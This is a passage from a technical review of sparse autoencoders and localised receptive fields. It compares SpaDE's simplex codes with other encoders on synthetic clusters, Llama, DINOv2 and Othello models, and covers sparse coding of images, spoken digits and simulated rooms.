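The simplest experiment used six round clusters in the plane, spaced 60° apart around the origin, with their centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from it. Each cluster had a million points with a standard deviation of about 0.15 in each direction, and every network had 128 units. The three inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so no straight line can separate one inner cluster from all the others.

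SpaDE's best units reached an F1 of 1.0 on both an inner and an outer cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU also scored 1.0 on the outer cluster, but at most 0.5 on the inner one. A unit scores 0.5 if it is active on the whole target cluster and on two others. The geometry alone would allow an F1 of about 0.67, since a half-plane can contain an inner cluster and just one outer cluster.

TopK had middling scores on both clusters. It should have been able to do better, since the six clusters lie in six different directions. With k = 1 and one unit per cluster, nearly every point would activate the right unit, but the smallest k in the experiment was 4. TopK did reconstruct the data best when many units could be active, but it used two units as perpendicular axes for the whole plane, so accurate reconstruction can come from units that match no cluster.

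Another experiment tested whether the number of active units adapts to the data, using five clusters in 128 dimensions with equal total variance and intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. Each network had 512 units. TopK activated the same number of units for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, which meant k = 8 for the six-dimensional cluster. The other encoders used more units for clusters of higher dimension and mostly explained more than 80% of the variance. At one setting, the number of active SpaDE units almost equalled the dimension of each cluster.

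A simplex code requires roughly this match, because surrounding a point in d dimensions takes d + 1 landmarks. The match also means that fields in the largest cluster overlapped heavily. On average, a point there activated about a quarter of the network's units.

### Tests on trained networks

A more realistic test used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar expands symbols at random into English-like subject-verb-object sentences. Sparse autoencoders with 256 units learned from the transformers' 128-number activation vectors. The concepts to find were parts of speech, and SpaDE's best units had an F1 of 1.0. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and the sparsity at which they did best varied by part of speech.

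The tuning in this experiment favoured SpaDE's competitors. The researchers swept the sparsity settings for each competitor and reported the best scores, while SpaDE kept a setting chosen on the artificial clusters. SpaDE's codes also distinguished a word's position in the sentence more sharply than the other codes did. This detail is useful, but it suggests that some units covered only some instances of a part of speech.

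The last experiment trained sparse autoencoders with 200 units on the outputs of DINOv2, a vision network that learns from unlabelled images. The images came from Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes with about 1,500 images each. DINOv2 produces 261 vectors per image, most of them for small patches, and training went through all of these vectors 50 times. SpaDE had the units with the highest F1 scores in every class, reaching 1.0 for tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. Maps of where individual units responded showed fish fins, church windows and dogs' ears. The F1 scores measure only how well a unit picks out a class, so the maps are separate evidence that units also respond selectively to parts of objects.

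The landmarks also tiled the classes in a three-dimensional plot, but those three dimensions held only 24% of the variance in the activations, so the plot is weak evidence of tiling in the full space.

### Why these scores favour SpaDE

The synthetic data suit SpaDE particularly well because each input belongs to exactly one cluster, and distances to landmarks describe clusters better than other kinds of structure. Parts of speech and image classes are also mutually exclusive labels. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect units to behave differently when several concepts are present at once.

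The F1 scores describe only the best units, usually the top five for each concept and the top 20 in the grammar experiment. They are also higher for units that cover a whole cluster. If SpaDE divided a cluster evenly among ten units, each unit would score only 0.18, even if it responded to nothing outside the cluster.

Such division occurred in the plane, where an algorithm that grouped points by the similarity of their SpaDE codes split one of the six clusters in two. A related estimate of the number of distinct groups was far above six for SpaDE and well below six for the other encoders. Hindupur and colleagues warn that if the code is too sparse, SpaDE's units can respond to special cases instead of general concepts.

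The experiments also do not isolate the encoder as the cause. SpaDE differs from TopK in having a simplex code, individual offsets and a distance penalty during training. The comparison did not include a TopK network with individual offsets and the same penalty, which would show how much each of these contributes. The derivations establish which field shapes are possible, but the experiments only show which combinations of code, offsets and penalty found the labelled groups.

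### Results on Llama and Othello

Bhalla and colleagues mapped the units of several sparse autoencoders around the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled points in the three-dimensional space that holds most of the circle and coloured each point by its most active unit. The colours changed with angle for TopK, and straight boundaries separated them for networks with an l1 penalty, broadly as the theory predicts. The maps do not show complete receptive fields, because half-spaces overlap and each point shows only its strongest unit.

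SpaDE reconstructed Llama's activations much less accurately than the standard encoders, explaining about 62% of the variance. Of the 25 standard networks that Bhalla and colleagues trained, 24 explained between 84% and 89%, and one explained 96%. SpaDE left more than twice as much variance unexplained as almost any of them, so an explanation based on its units could miss a large part of what the model represents.

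The simplex constraint alone does not necessarily cause such a loss. Hindupur and colleagues prove that simplex codes can reconstruct data made of non-negative sums of atoms, provided the data are suitably rescaled and one extra landmark is at the origin. This is equivalent to leaving the data unscaled and making the atoms long enough to enclose every input. But those atoms can lie far from the data, in which case using them incurs a large distance penalty.

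SpaDE was not the best encoder on a task with Othello positions either. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) tested eight kinds of sparse autoencoder on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict moves. The task was to detect illegal moves from the distance between the codes for successive moves, which tends to be unusually short when a move is illegal. Each autoencoder had 8,192 units, with 184 to 260 active on average. The best was a gated autoencoder, which computes whether a unit is active separately from how active it is. Its units have half-space fields. With its codes, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for OthelloGPT's raw activations.

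This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of field shape. The gated network came from an earlier project and was trained on raw activations, while SpaDE was trained on rescaled ones. The task also measures how a code changes between moves, not whether its units are interpretable. But an Othello position is a harder case for SpaDE than any of the clusters, because it specifies the state of 64 squares at once.

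## Why a simplex code cannot separate concepts that occur together

A sentence can mention both a weekday and a month. Under superposition, a language model's activation vector for that sentence is roughly the sum of a point on a weekday manifold and a point on a month manifold. The arguments for local fields so far have depended on each input lying on only one manifold. When every input is such a sum, landmarks among the data develop fields for combinations, such as Tuesdays in March, and no unit represents Tuesday or March alone.

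### Directions and points

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dictionary. If concepts are directions, every atom has length one and the activities can be any non-negative numbers. If concepts are points, the atoms can lie anywhere and the activities lie on the probability simplex.

Suppose an input is m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ come from two different manifolds. If units represent directions, one group can reconstruct m₁ and another m₂, and deleting the second group leaves m₁ however active that group was. On a simplex, the activities of the two groups must sum to one. With one landmark at m₁ and another at m₂, equal activities produce ½m₁ + ½m₂, which is half of the input. A landmark at m₁ + m₂ can reconstruct the full input, but it doesn't belong to either concept alone.

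Additive codes can separate concepts, but they don't always. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with four units, trained on sums of four features. Each feature got its own unit when the features occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, two of the units mixed those two features, because one active unit could then represent both.

### Covering a manifold with landmarks

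For dictionaries of points, Bhalla and colleagues define a standard of success called simplicial capture. The landmarks of all units that are active on at least one input from the manifold capture it at precision ε if each landmark lies within ε of the manifold and every point of the manifold lies within ε of a landmark. Eight landmarks evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 capture it at precision 0.39, since the points midway between two neighboring landmarks are 0.39 from both. The three distant landmarks that enclosed this circle in an earlier example reconstructed it perfectly, but each lies at distance 1 from it, so they fail at any precision below 1.

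Landmarks that cover a manifold this well also reveal its topology. A Vietoris–Rips complex is built by joining every pair of landmarks that are at most r apart, filling in the triangle wherever three landmarks are all joined, and doing the same for larger groups. For the eight landmarks, the complex consists of separate points when r is below 0.77, forms a single loop, like the circle, when r is between 0.77 and 1.85, and has no loop when r is larger. *Demystifying Latschev's Theorem* (2023) and *Homotopy Reconstruction via the Cech Complex and the Vietoris-Rips Complex* (2019) give conditions under which the complex has the same connected pieces, loops and cavities as the manifold. The landmarks must be dense enough for the manifold's curvature, and r must be in a suitable range.

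The same graph can separate several manifolds if each input lies on only one of them. If the manifolds are at least a distance s apart, any r between 2ε and s − 2ε joins the landmarks of each manifold without linking them to those of another manifold.

### The lemma

This separation fails when inputs are sums. Suppose that two manifolds, M₁ and M₂, lie in orthogonal subspaces, so every vector in one subspace is at right angles to every vector in the other. All the sums m₁ + m₂ make up the joint manifold. Suppose also that every point of M₂ is at least δ from the origin. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if landmarks capture the joint manifold at precision ε, each of them is at least δ − ε from M₁. The proof has four steps:

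1. A landmark P lies within ε of some sum, so P = m₁ + m₂ + e, where the error e has length at most ε.
2. The difference between P and any other point m₁′ of M₁ is (m₁ − m₁′) + m₂ + e.
3. Project this difference onto the second subspace. The term m₁ − m₁′ vanishes, m₂ stays as it is, and e cannot become longer.
4. The projection therefore has length at least δ − ε. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so P is at least that far from m₁′.

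By the same argument, the landmarks stay away from M₂ if M₁ avoids the origin.

The condition about the origin matters because the second concept may be absent from some inputs. Its contribution to those inputs is then zero, so their landmarks can lie on M₁ itself. But these landmarks don't separate the two concepts in inputs that contain both.

### Two circles

Let both manifolds be circles of radius one in orthogonal planes, so that each input is (cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β). The inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Both circles are at distance 1 from the origin, so every landmark is at least 1 − ε from either circle, and exactly 1 if it lies on the torus. A dense set of landmarks reveals the topology of a torus, with two independent loops and one cavity, instead of two separate circles.

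An additive code needs 8 + 8 = 16 units to give each of two circles eight local fields. A joint code needs one landmark for each pair of fields, or 8 × 8 = 64 units. With five circles, the additive code needs 40 units and the joint code needs 32,768, as many as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B autoencoders have.

The simplex constraint alone does not force the joint solution. Suppose a₁ to a₈ and b₁ to b₈ are evenly spaced points on the two circles, and the landmarks are twice as far from the origin, at 2a₁ to 2a₈ and 2b₁ to 2b₈. The input a₁ + b₃ then has activity ½ at 2a₁ and ½ at 2b₃. If each group of eight always has a total activity of ½, these 16 units can reconstruct every input to within 0.11, and each unit has a local field on one circle.

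But these landmarks are about 1.41 from the nearest input, so they fail the test of simplicial capture at any useful precision. Their distance penalty is also at least 2 on every input, whereas with 64 joint landmarks the penalty can be kept to about 0.30 or less. Even with only 16 joint landmarks, in a four-by-four grid on the torus, which code has the lower K-Deep Simplex loss depends on the penalty's weight λ. At λ = 0.01, the separated code has about half the average loss of the grid. At λ = 0.5, which Tasissa and colleagues used for handwritten digits, the grid has less than half the average loss of the separated code. The pressure to combine concepts therefore comes from keeping landmarks near the data, which also makes simplex codes local. SpaDE trains with the same penalty, so the same pressure applies.

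### What a joint unit means

A joint unit has a local field, but a researcher can easily mistake what it represents. With one field for each weekday and each month, an additive code needs 19 units and a joint code needs 84. Suppose a researcher tests the joint unit for Tuesdays in March using only sentences that mention March. Its tuning curve has a clean peak at Tuesday, so it looks like a Tuesday unit, but it never responds to sentences about June.

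When all months are equally common, the unit has an F1 of only 0.15 for Tuesday, because the code spreads that concept over 12 units. Adding the activities of all 12 detects Tuesday well, so the code keeps the information, but the researcher has to know which units to add. Increasing this unit's activity to steer the model would push it towards both Tuesday and March.

A joint code needs fewer landmarks when few combinations occur. If the two angles on the torus were always equal, the data would form a single loop, which a few landmarks could cover. Splitting the code into two circles would then hide that the angles always vary together.

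### A separate simplex for each concept

Bhalla and colleagues mention two possible remedies, a blockwise simplex and a Minkowski sum, but leave them for future work. In a blockwise simplex, the units are divided into groups, the activities within each group sum to one, and the decoder adds the groups' outputs. Each group's output can be anywhere in the convex hull of its own landmarks, so the possible totals fill the Minkowski sum of these hulls, which is the set of all sums that take one point from each hull. The two remedies are therefore the same construction, with the first describing its codes and the second describing the outputs those codes can produce.

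For the two circles, two blocks of eight units are enough, and distances still select nearby landmarks. If a is a landmark in the first circle's plane, then

‖m₁ + m₂ − a‖² = ‖m₁ − a‖² + ‖m₂‖²

The last term is the same for every unit in the block, so the second concept doesn't affect which landmarks are closest. This no longer holds when the subspaces overlap, as some must if their dimensions add up to more than the activation space has. An extra term, −2m₂·a, then varies between landmarks, so the second concept shifts the first concept's receptive fields.

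The decoder can reach exactly the same points with two blocks of eight landmarks as with the 64 joint landmarks, because the convex hull of a Minkowski sum always equals the Minkowski sum of the convex hulls. This contradicts Bhalla and colleagues, who describe the hull of the joint landmarks as fundamentally different from the sum of the two hulls. The two arrangements differ only in the codes they assign to those points, and therefore in what each unit means.

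A blockwise code also has to determine which units belong together and which blocks are active. A block that always sums to one would contribute something even when its concept is absent. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) avoids this by letting only a few blocks be active on each input. It proposes that vision models represent images this way, for example with one block for the kind of animal, another for position and another for depth.

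The paper's main theoretical argument is based on attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The layer then transforms the heads' outputs linearly and adds them, so the possible results form a Minkowski sum of convex hulls. But the vectors being averaged depend on the input, so this doesn't show that one fixed set of landmarks works for every input.

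The final region does not determine the blocks either. *Into the Rabbit Hull* shows that a Minkowski sum can generally be split up in more than one way. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles, one upside down, and also the sum of three line segments. The same hexagon could represent two concepts with three values each or three concepts with two values each. If inputs use only the corners of these shapes, both versions produce the same seven points, the hexagon's corners and its centre, and differ only in how often each point occurs. When all combinations are equally likely, the centre occurs in a third of the inputs for the triangles and a quarter for the segments. The paper suggests using attention weights and activations from earlier layers to recover the blocks.

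### Tests of the remedies

The assumption that networks store concepts separately has some direct support. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token stood for one combination of the processes' outputs, and the data didn't label the individual outputs. Tracking all combinations of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. After training on independent processes, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance, and the main dimensions for different processes were nearly orthogonal. For three of the processes, the model has to track a probability distribution over three states, which is a point in a triangle. The sum of these triangles is the kind of structure that a blockwise simplex assumes.

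The transformers tended to use this separate form even when it lost information. When Shai and colleagues replaced 20% of the tokens with random ones, an ideal predictor's beliefs about the five processes became linked, but the activations stayed close to the separate form. With more noise, the models first learned the separate form and only later used more dimensions. These results concern the structure of activations in small models and don't show that a sparse code can find the blocks.

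*Into the Rabbit Hull* offers what it describes as preliminary evidence from DINOv2. With only about ten landmarks per image, archetypal analysis reconstructed the patch vectors as well as a sparse autoencoder did. This supports the idea that the vectors for one image are mixtures of a few landmarks. But archetypal analysis uses a single simplex, so the comparison doesn't test whether contributions from several blocks add together. Archetypal analysis also fits new landmarks to each image, which gives it an advantage over a dictionary shared by all images. The landmarks' activities fell into clusters of units that were active together, which suggests blocks but doesn't identify the concepts behind them. A simplex-shaped cloud of activations can also be an artefact of tiling, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a test to distinguish such artefacts from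 true mixtures.

Blockwise simplex codes already exist for other purposes. *Simplicial Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning and Downstream Classification* (2022) applies a softmax within each block, so the activities are positive and sum to one, and uses the code to classify images. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) uses the same construction to help agents learn from fewer trials. Good performance on these tasks doesn't require each block to match a concept. Softmax never gives an activity of exactly zero, so every unit's receptive field, strictly defined, is the whole input space.

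In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues ran the closest test of additive against averaged codes. They embedded 128 known factors, half line segments and half curved manifolds, in a 128-dimensional space, and made each input the sum of four of them. They then measured how much of the variance in each factor's contribution a single block of a code could reconstruct.

| Method | How it combines blocks | Variance explained |
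|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analysers | Weighted average | 0.38 |
| The same subspaces, decoded differently | Sum | 0.88 |
| Three block-sparse codes | Sum | 0.93–0.97 |

A mixture of factor analysers assumes that each input comes from one of many low-dimensional regions, so its weights are the probabilities that each region produced the input, and they sum to one. Averaging with these weights suits inputs that come from a single region, but here four factors were present together. Adding the same learned subspaces instead of averaging them gave a large improvement, which shows that the averaging caused much of the failure.

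In the successful codes, each block has a few coordinates that can be positive or negative, instead of a simplex, and the code keeps the blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest. As *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains, such a code is sparse across concepts but dense within each one. A block can therefore stay active around an entire circle, which separates the circle from other concepts but loses the local receptive fields.

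The scoring also favours blocks that span a whole manifold. Fel and colleagues allowed an ordinary sparse autoencoder only as many units per factor as the factor's embedding dimension, which is two for a circle. A code with eight local units for each circle would separate the circles perfectly and still score badly. A better test for local codes would be to train a blockwise simplex code on the same data and check whether each unit's receptive field depends on one factor or on a combination of factors.

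## Localised units in networks trained on images, sounds and simulated rooms

A small patch of a photograph is often a sum of several parts, such as two crossing edges. Sparse coding, which first made localised units famous, represents a patch as a sum of atoms whose activities need not sum to one. Researchers have since found localised units in networks with quite different constraints, and in some with no constraint on activity. The units are local in pixels in most work on images, and local on the data manifold in work on simulated rooms.

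### Sparse coding of photographs

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, approximated each image patch I by a weighted sum of atoms φᵢ and minimised

‖I − Σaᵢφᵢ‖² + λΣS(aᵢ/σ)

The activities aᵢ can be negative, σ is a fixed scale, and S is a penalty on activity. The researchers tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results. All three give a lower total penalty to a few strong activities than to many weak ones with the same sum of squares. With log(1 + x²), for example, the total is 1.39 for the activities (1, 1) and 1.10 for (1.41, 0).

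The training data were 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. For each patch, the network found the activities that minimised the objective function, keeping the atoms fixed. After every 100 patches, it moved each atom towards the parts of the patches that the reconstructions had missed, in proportion to that unit's activity. It also adjusted the atoms' lengths so that all the activities kept the same variance. The 192 atoms settled after about 4,000 of these updates.

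Most of the patterns learned by Olshausen and Field's network were small and striped, with light and dark bands at one orientation in one part of the patch and almost nothing elsewhere. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges. When Olshausen and Field presented single bright spots at every position, the units' responses gave nearly the same patterns. These units are therefore local in pixels, though not necessarily on the data manifold.

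Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave atoms that covered the whole patch. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Scrambling the images' phases removed the edges but kept these correlations, so the atoms looked the same.

But sparsity doesn't produce small atoms from every kind of data. Olshausen and Field also made artificial images by adding together a few gratings (waves that fill the whole patch), and the same algorithm learned the gratings. From images of scattered bright pixels, it learned single pixels. The algorithm finds the parts that allow a sparse description, and in photographs those are mostly short pieces of edge.

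Training also made the units more selective. Kurtosis, which is high for a unit that is usually nearly inactive and occasionally very active, was 20 with the learned atoms and 7 with random ones. Even the random atoms gave fairly selective units because the encoder suppresses weak activities whatever the atoms are.

### Adding a distance penalty

On average, the atoms matched recorded cells reasonably well. They covered about 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with 1.5 for the cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2. The variety of shapes matched less well. Huml, Tasissa and Ba (2023), in *Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1*, point out that macaque recordings include many round, blob-like fields. The original model rarely produces these and produces too many fields with several long stripes.

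Huml, Tasissa and Ba (2024), in *Clustering Inductive Biases with Unrolled Networks*, trained an autoencoder on the original photographs using the simplex codes and distance penalty of K-Deep Simplex. To compare shapes, they fitted each receptive field with a Gabor function, a wave that fades with distance from its centre. The wave's phase determines whether a stripe or a boundary between light and dark runs through the centre. The phases cluster around two values in the macaque data but are heavily skewed in the original model. They attribute the skew to the missing blobs. With the distance penalty, there were more blobs and the phases were distributed more symmetrically, which they describe as a match for the macaque data. The evidence in both papers is a visual comparison of histograms, with no measure of how close the match is.

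The experiment changed more than the penalty, because it also required the activities to be non-negative and sum to one. Other models produce blobs without any distance penalty. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, report that an earlier model by Rehn and Sommer produced the full range of shapes by limiting the number of active units instead of their average activity. Zylberberg and colleagues' own network had 1,536 units that fired rarely and inhibited one another, and it also learned blobs, striped fields and long edge detectors. The spiking model in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025) learned both blobs and stripes. The type of sparsity and the number of units may both matter more than distance. Zylberberg and colleagues used six units per pixel, while Olshausen and Field used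 fewer units than pixels.

Huml and colleagues measured locality in pixels, although the distance penalty encourages locality on the data manifold. The penalty pulls each atom towards whole inputs, and few photographs are blank outside one small area. They were surprised to find small striped filters even after training on complete 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 images. Their main evidence for locality on the manifold is a two-dimensional plot of codes for handwritten digits, where the codes form clusters. The plot shows that similar images have similar codes, but not the range of images any one unit responds to.

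### Localised filters without a sparsity term

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt trained an ordinary classifier with 100 hidden units and no penalty on activities or weights. Its task was to distinguish two classes of artificial 28 × 28 pixel images that differed only in how far the correlations between pixels extended. To make each image, they generated smooth Gaussian noise and passed every pixel through a function that levels off at both ends. At high gain, most pixels end up close to one of two values, so the image consists of light and dark regions with sharp edges.

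The network classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its units, those that detected long-range correlations, had large weights in just one small area. The others learned wave-like patterns across the whole image. To measure this difference, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio of the weights w:

IPR = Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)²

It is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and 1/784 if all 784 weights have the same size. Like the Treves–Rolls sparseness, it does not depend on the distance between weights, but pictures of the weights show that the large ones are next to each other.

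As a control, the researchers trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became localised and the ratio stayed near zero throughout training. Localisation must therefore depend on statistics beyond pairwise correlations. In a simplified model with one unit, removing the term for the non-Gaussian part of the fourth-order statistics also prevented localisation.

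A fully connected network can learn which pixels are neighbours only from the images. In the one-dimensional version of the task, the localised fields closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network, which are small by design. "Local" here means local in pixels, as in the work of Olshausen and Field.

### How one unit's weights become localised

Lufkin and colleagues explain this process for a single ReLU unit that learns to output 1 for images with long-range correlations and 0 for the others. They assume that the image statistics are the same at every position, that an image and its negative are equally likely, and that distant pixels are almost independent. Early in training, the weights then change approximately as

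dw/dt ∝ φ(Σ₁w / √(w·Σ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. Each entry of Σ₁w is a weighted sum of the weights around one position, so it is large where neighbouring weights are large and have the same sign. The function φ, which the researchers call the amplifier, acts on each of these local sums separately. The second term in the equation limits the overall size of the weights.

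Localisation depends on the shape of φ, which depends in turn on how the values of a single pixel are distributed. For Gaussian pixels with a variance of one, the formula for φ simplifies to a straight line, φ(a) = √(2/π)·a. For pixels that are always 1 or −1, it curves upwards:

| Scaled local sum a | φ(a) for Gaussian pixels | φ(a) for pixels of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.436 |
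| 0.9 | 0.718 | 0.961 |

With Gaussian pixels, a position with a local sum of 0.9 receives 1.8 times as much growth from φ as one with a local sum of 0.5. With ±1 pixels, the ratio is 2.2, so a small random bump in the initial weights outgrows its surroundings, and the weights elsewhere shrink because the overall size is limited. With a linear amplifier, the weights settle into a wave instead.

For other distributions, the main factor is the kurtosis κ of the pixel values, which for a mean of zero is ⟨x⁴⟩/⟨x²⟩². It is 3 for a Gaussian and 1 for values of ±1. When the variance is one,

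φ(a) ≈ √(2/π)·(a + (3 − κ)a³/6)

so the amplifier curves upwards if κ is below 3 and downwards if it is above 3. Excess kurtosis is κ − 3, and Lufkin and colleagues predict localisation when it is sufficiently negative. The approximation is unreliable near zero, because φ can curve one way for small local sums and the other way for large ones.

Simulations agreed with this prediction. For two families of images and 30 random starting points, the inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to zero when it was positive. For ±1 pixels, the equation also correctly predicted the position of the bump's peak in 26 of 28 runs. Networks with ten hidden units followed the same pattern, although not every unit became localised when the output weights could also change.

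Non-Gaussian data alone are not enough to make a unit localised. Lufkin and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on the two covariance matrices, that the unit's weights form a wave whenever the data have an elliptical distribution, one whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. In one of their examples, the data have such heavy tails that the kurtosis of the unit's summed input is infinite, and the weights still formed a wave.

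Explicit objectives can produce localised filters from a wider range of data. Independent component analysis, a method related to sparse coding, searches for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. It learned localised filters from images with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, far above the range in which the classifier's units become localised. A sparsity term is therefore unnecessary for some data but may be needed for others. The explanation also does not account for the orientation of filters learned from photographs, since the single unit's bumps have no preferred orientation.

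These units respond to small patches of pixels, but they are not selective among images. An image and its negative are equally likely, and a ReLU unit without an offset responds to exactly one of them unless its summed input is zero, so it is active on half of the data. The experiments show that local weights can arise without sparsity, but not that units can become selective for local regions of a data manifold without it.

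### Sparse weights in networks for spoken digits

*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) studies a penalty on weights, rather than on activities, in recurrent networks that classify spoken digits. A model of the inner ear split each recording into frequency channels, and every unit received all of them. Without a penalty, the input weights stayed spread across the channels. An l1 penalty drove most of them to zero, and the rest formed broad, overlapping frequency bands that differed between units. In the network shown in the paper, 26 units lost all their input from the sound.

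The penalty applies equally to every channel, so the bands must come from the data and the task. These units are local in the network's input channels, which are the equivalent of pixels here. The penalty also improved accuracy on new recordings, but networks whose units the researchers had restricted to neighbouring channels did better still. That advantage disappeared when they scrambled the channel order before assigning channels to units, so fewer connections alone could not explain it.

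### Place fields in simulated rooms

Amil and colleagues tested locality on a data manifold most directly, by training autoencoders on views from inside simulated rooms. They used four environments from Animal-AI, a collection of virtual tasks modelled on tests of animal intelligence. They took 10,000 colour images in each environment, from random positions and directions, and trained a separate autoencoder for each one. A convolutional encoder reduced each 84 × 84 pixel image to the activities of 1,000 ReLU units.

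The "dense" autoencoders only had to reconstruct the images. The "sparse" ones had an extra term in their loss. For a batch of m images and n units, with the codes as the rows of a matrix Z, they minimised

(1/m)‖X − X̂‖² + (λ/mn)‖I − ZᵀZ‖

where X contains the images, X̂ their reconstructions, and I is the identity matrix. The second norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Training stopped at the same reconstruction error for both kinds, so any difference between them did not come from one reconstructing the images better.

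Amil and colleagues divided the floor into a 60 × 60 grid, averaged each unit's activity in every bin and smoothed the result. They counted a connected region where activity exceeded 20% of the unit's peak as a place field if it covered between 3% and 50% of the floor. Many dense units were active almost everywhere and had no place field. Most sparse units had one or two, and their average spatial information was significantly higher than that of the dense units.

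The penalty changed how individual units responded, but a linear decoder recovered the camera's position equally well from both codes. Similarly, the two units with tuning curves cos θ and sin θ together determine an angle as precisely as a set of narrow fields, although neither unit is local. The decoder used the smoothed activity maps, which average over viewing directions, so the result doesn't establish that the codes are equally informative about position in every individual image.

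Position is only one of the things that vary between these images. The network never received coordinates, so a unit can have a place field only because the views from that part of the room look alike. Amil and colleagues therefore also looked for receptive fields among the images, using the two-dimensional plots of CLIP vectors described earlier. Together, the sparse units' fields covered the whole plot, and they overlapped much less than those of the dense units across a range of activity thresholds. The sparse units' fields are therefore local on the data manifold, as far as a two-dimensional plot can show.

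They also set one sparse unit to its highest recorded activity, set all the others to zero, and ran the decoder. In the examples shown, the output looked like a training image. Such a unit acts much like a landmark, because the decoder can produce a recognisable input from it alone. Different units often had similar decoder weights even though their activities were almost uncorrelated, as one would expect of landmarks for similar views.

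A sparse autoencoder trained in one environment had about the same number of place fields, spatial information and decoding error when tested on the other three, so its place fields didn't depend on having seen a particular room. Nearby views look alike in any room, so almost any network will have some spatial tuning. The contrast with the dense autoencoder is therefore more informative than place fields alone.

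Agents that learned the Animal-AI tasks by trial and error did better with the sparse code in one environment, worse in two and about the same in the fourth.

### What the sparse term rewards

The extra term in the loss is not an l1 penalty. The matrix ZᵀZ is the Gram matrix of the units, with one entry for every pair of units, and the term pushes it towards the identity. An example with two images and two units shows the difference:

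| Codes for the two images | Total activity (l1) | ‖I − ZᵀZ‖ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (½, ½) and (½, ½) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |

All three pairs of codes have the same l1 penalty. The Gram matrix term favours the first, in which both units are active but on different images. Its off-diagonal entries penalise units for being active together, and its diagonal entries penalise units for being silent or too active. An l1 penalty allows a unit to stay silent on every input, and Amil and colleagues preferred their own term partly because it made such dead units less common.

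The term can also be expressed in terms of similarities between images. Expanding the squares gives

‖I − ZᵀZ‖² = ‖I − ZZᵀ‖² + n − m

where the identity matrix on the right has one row per image. ZZᵀ is the matrix Q from similarity matching, which contains the inner products between codes. With 1,000 units and batches of 256 images, n − m is always 744. Decorrelating the units is therefore the same as pushing the codes of any two images in a batch towards an inner product of zero, at which non-negative codes share no active unit.

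This goal is almost the opposite of similarity matching. Amil and colleagues found that similarity between codes followed similarity between images in the dense autoencoders, but the sparse term disrupted this relationship. The variance of the sparse codes was also spread almost evenly over many dimensions. Preserving similarity is therefore not necessary for local fields.

The term does not itself favour local fields, because it penalises two images for sharing a unit whether or not they look alike. But with 10,000 images and 1,000 units, some images must share units. If two images activate only the same unit, the decoder can distinguish them only by how strongly each activates it, so the reconstruction error is lowest when the images are nearly identical. Minimising this error therefore favours grouping similar images, much as k-means does.

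The evidence applies only to this term. An l1 or TopK autoencoder limits activity without directly penalising pairs of units for being active together, so it might divide the same images differently.

### Frequency fields in sound

Amil and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tone that rose steadily from 10 to 80 Hz over 100 seconds. They cut it into 99,001 overlapping one-second clips and trained an autoencoder with 100 units on the waveforms. The sparse units each responded to a narrow range of frequencies and together covered the whole range, but the dense units had no localised receptive fields.

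This experiment used fewer units than clips in a batch, so the Gram matrix of the units could equal the identity. With non-negative activities, each clip would then activate at most one unit, which is complete shattering. The loss pushed the network toward this limit, though the trained network may not have reached it.

These fields are local on the data manifold but not in the input coordinates. A waveform has one number for each moment, and a steady tone affects all of them. In the experiment on spoken digits, by contrast, frequency was an input coordinate, so a unit with weights on a few neighbouring channels was also limited to a band of frequencies.

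When Amil and colleagues sampled more training clips near 45 Hz, the fields became denser around that frequency. They suggest that this effect could explain why rats have more place fields near rewards, since the animals spend more time there. A cluster of units in one region may therefore reflect the amount of training data from that region rather than its importance to the task.

### Other models of place cells

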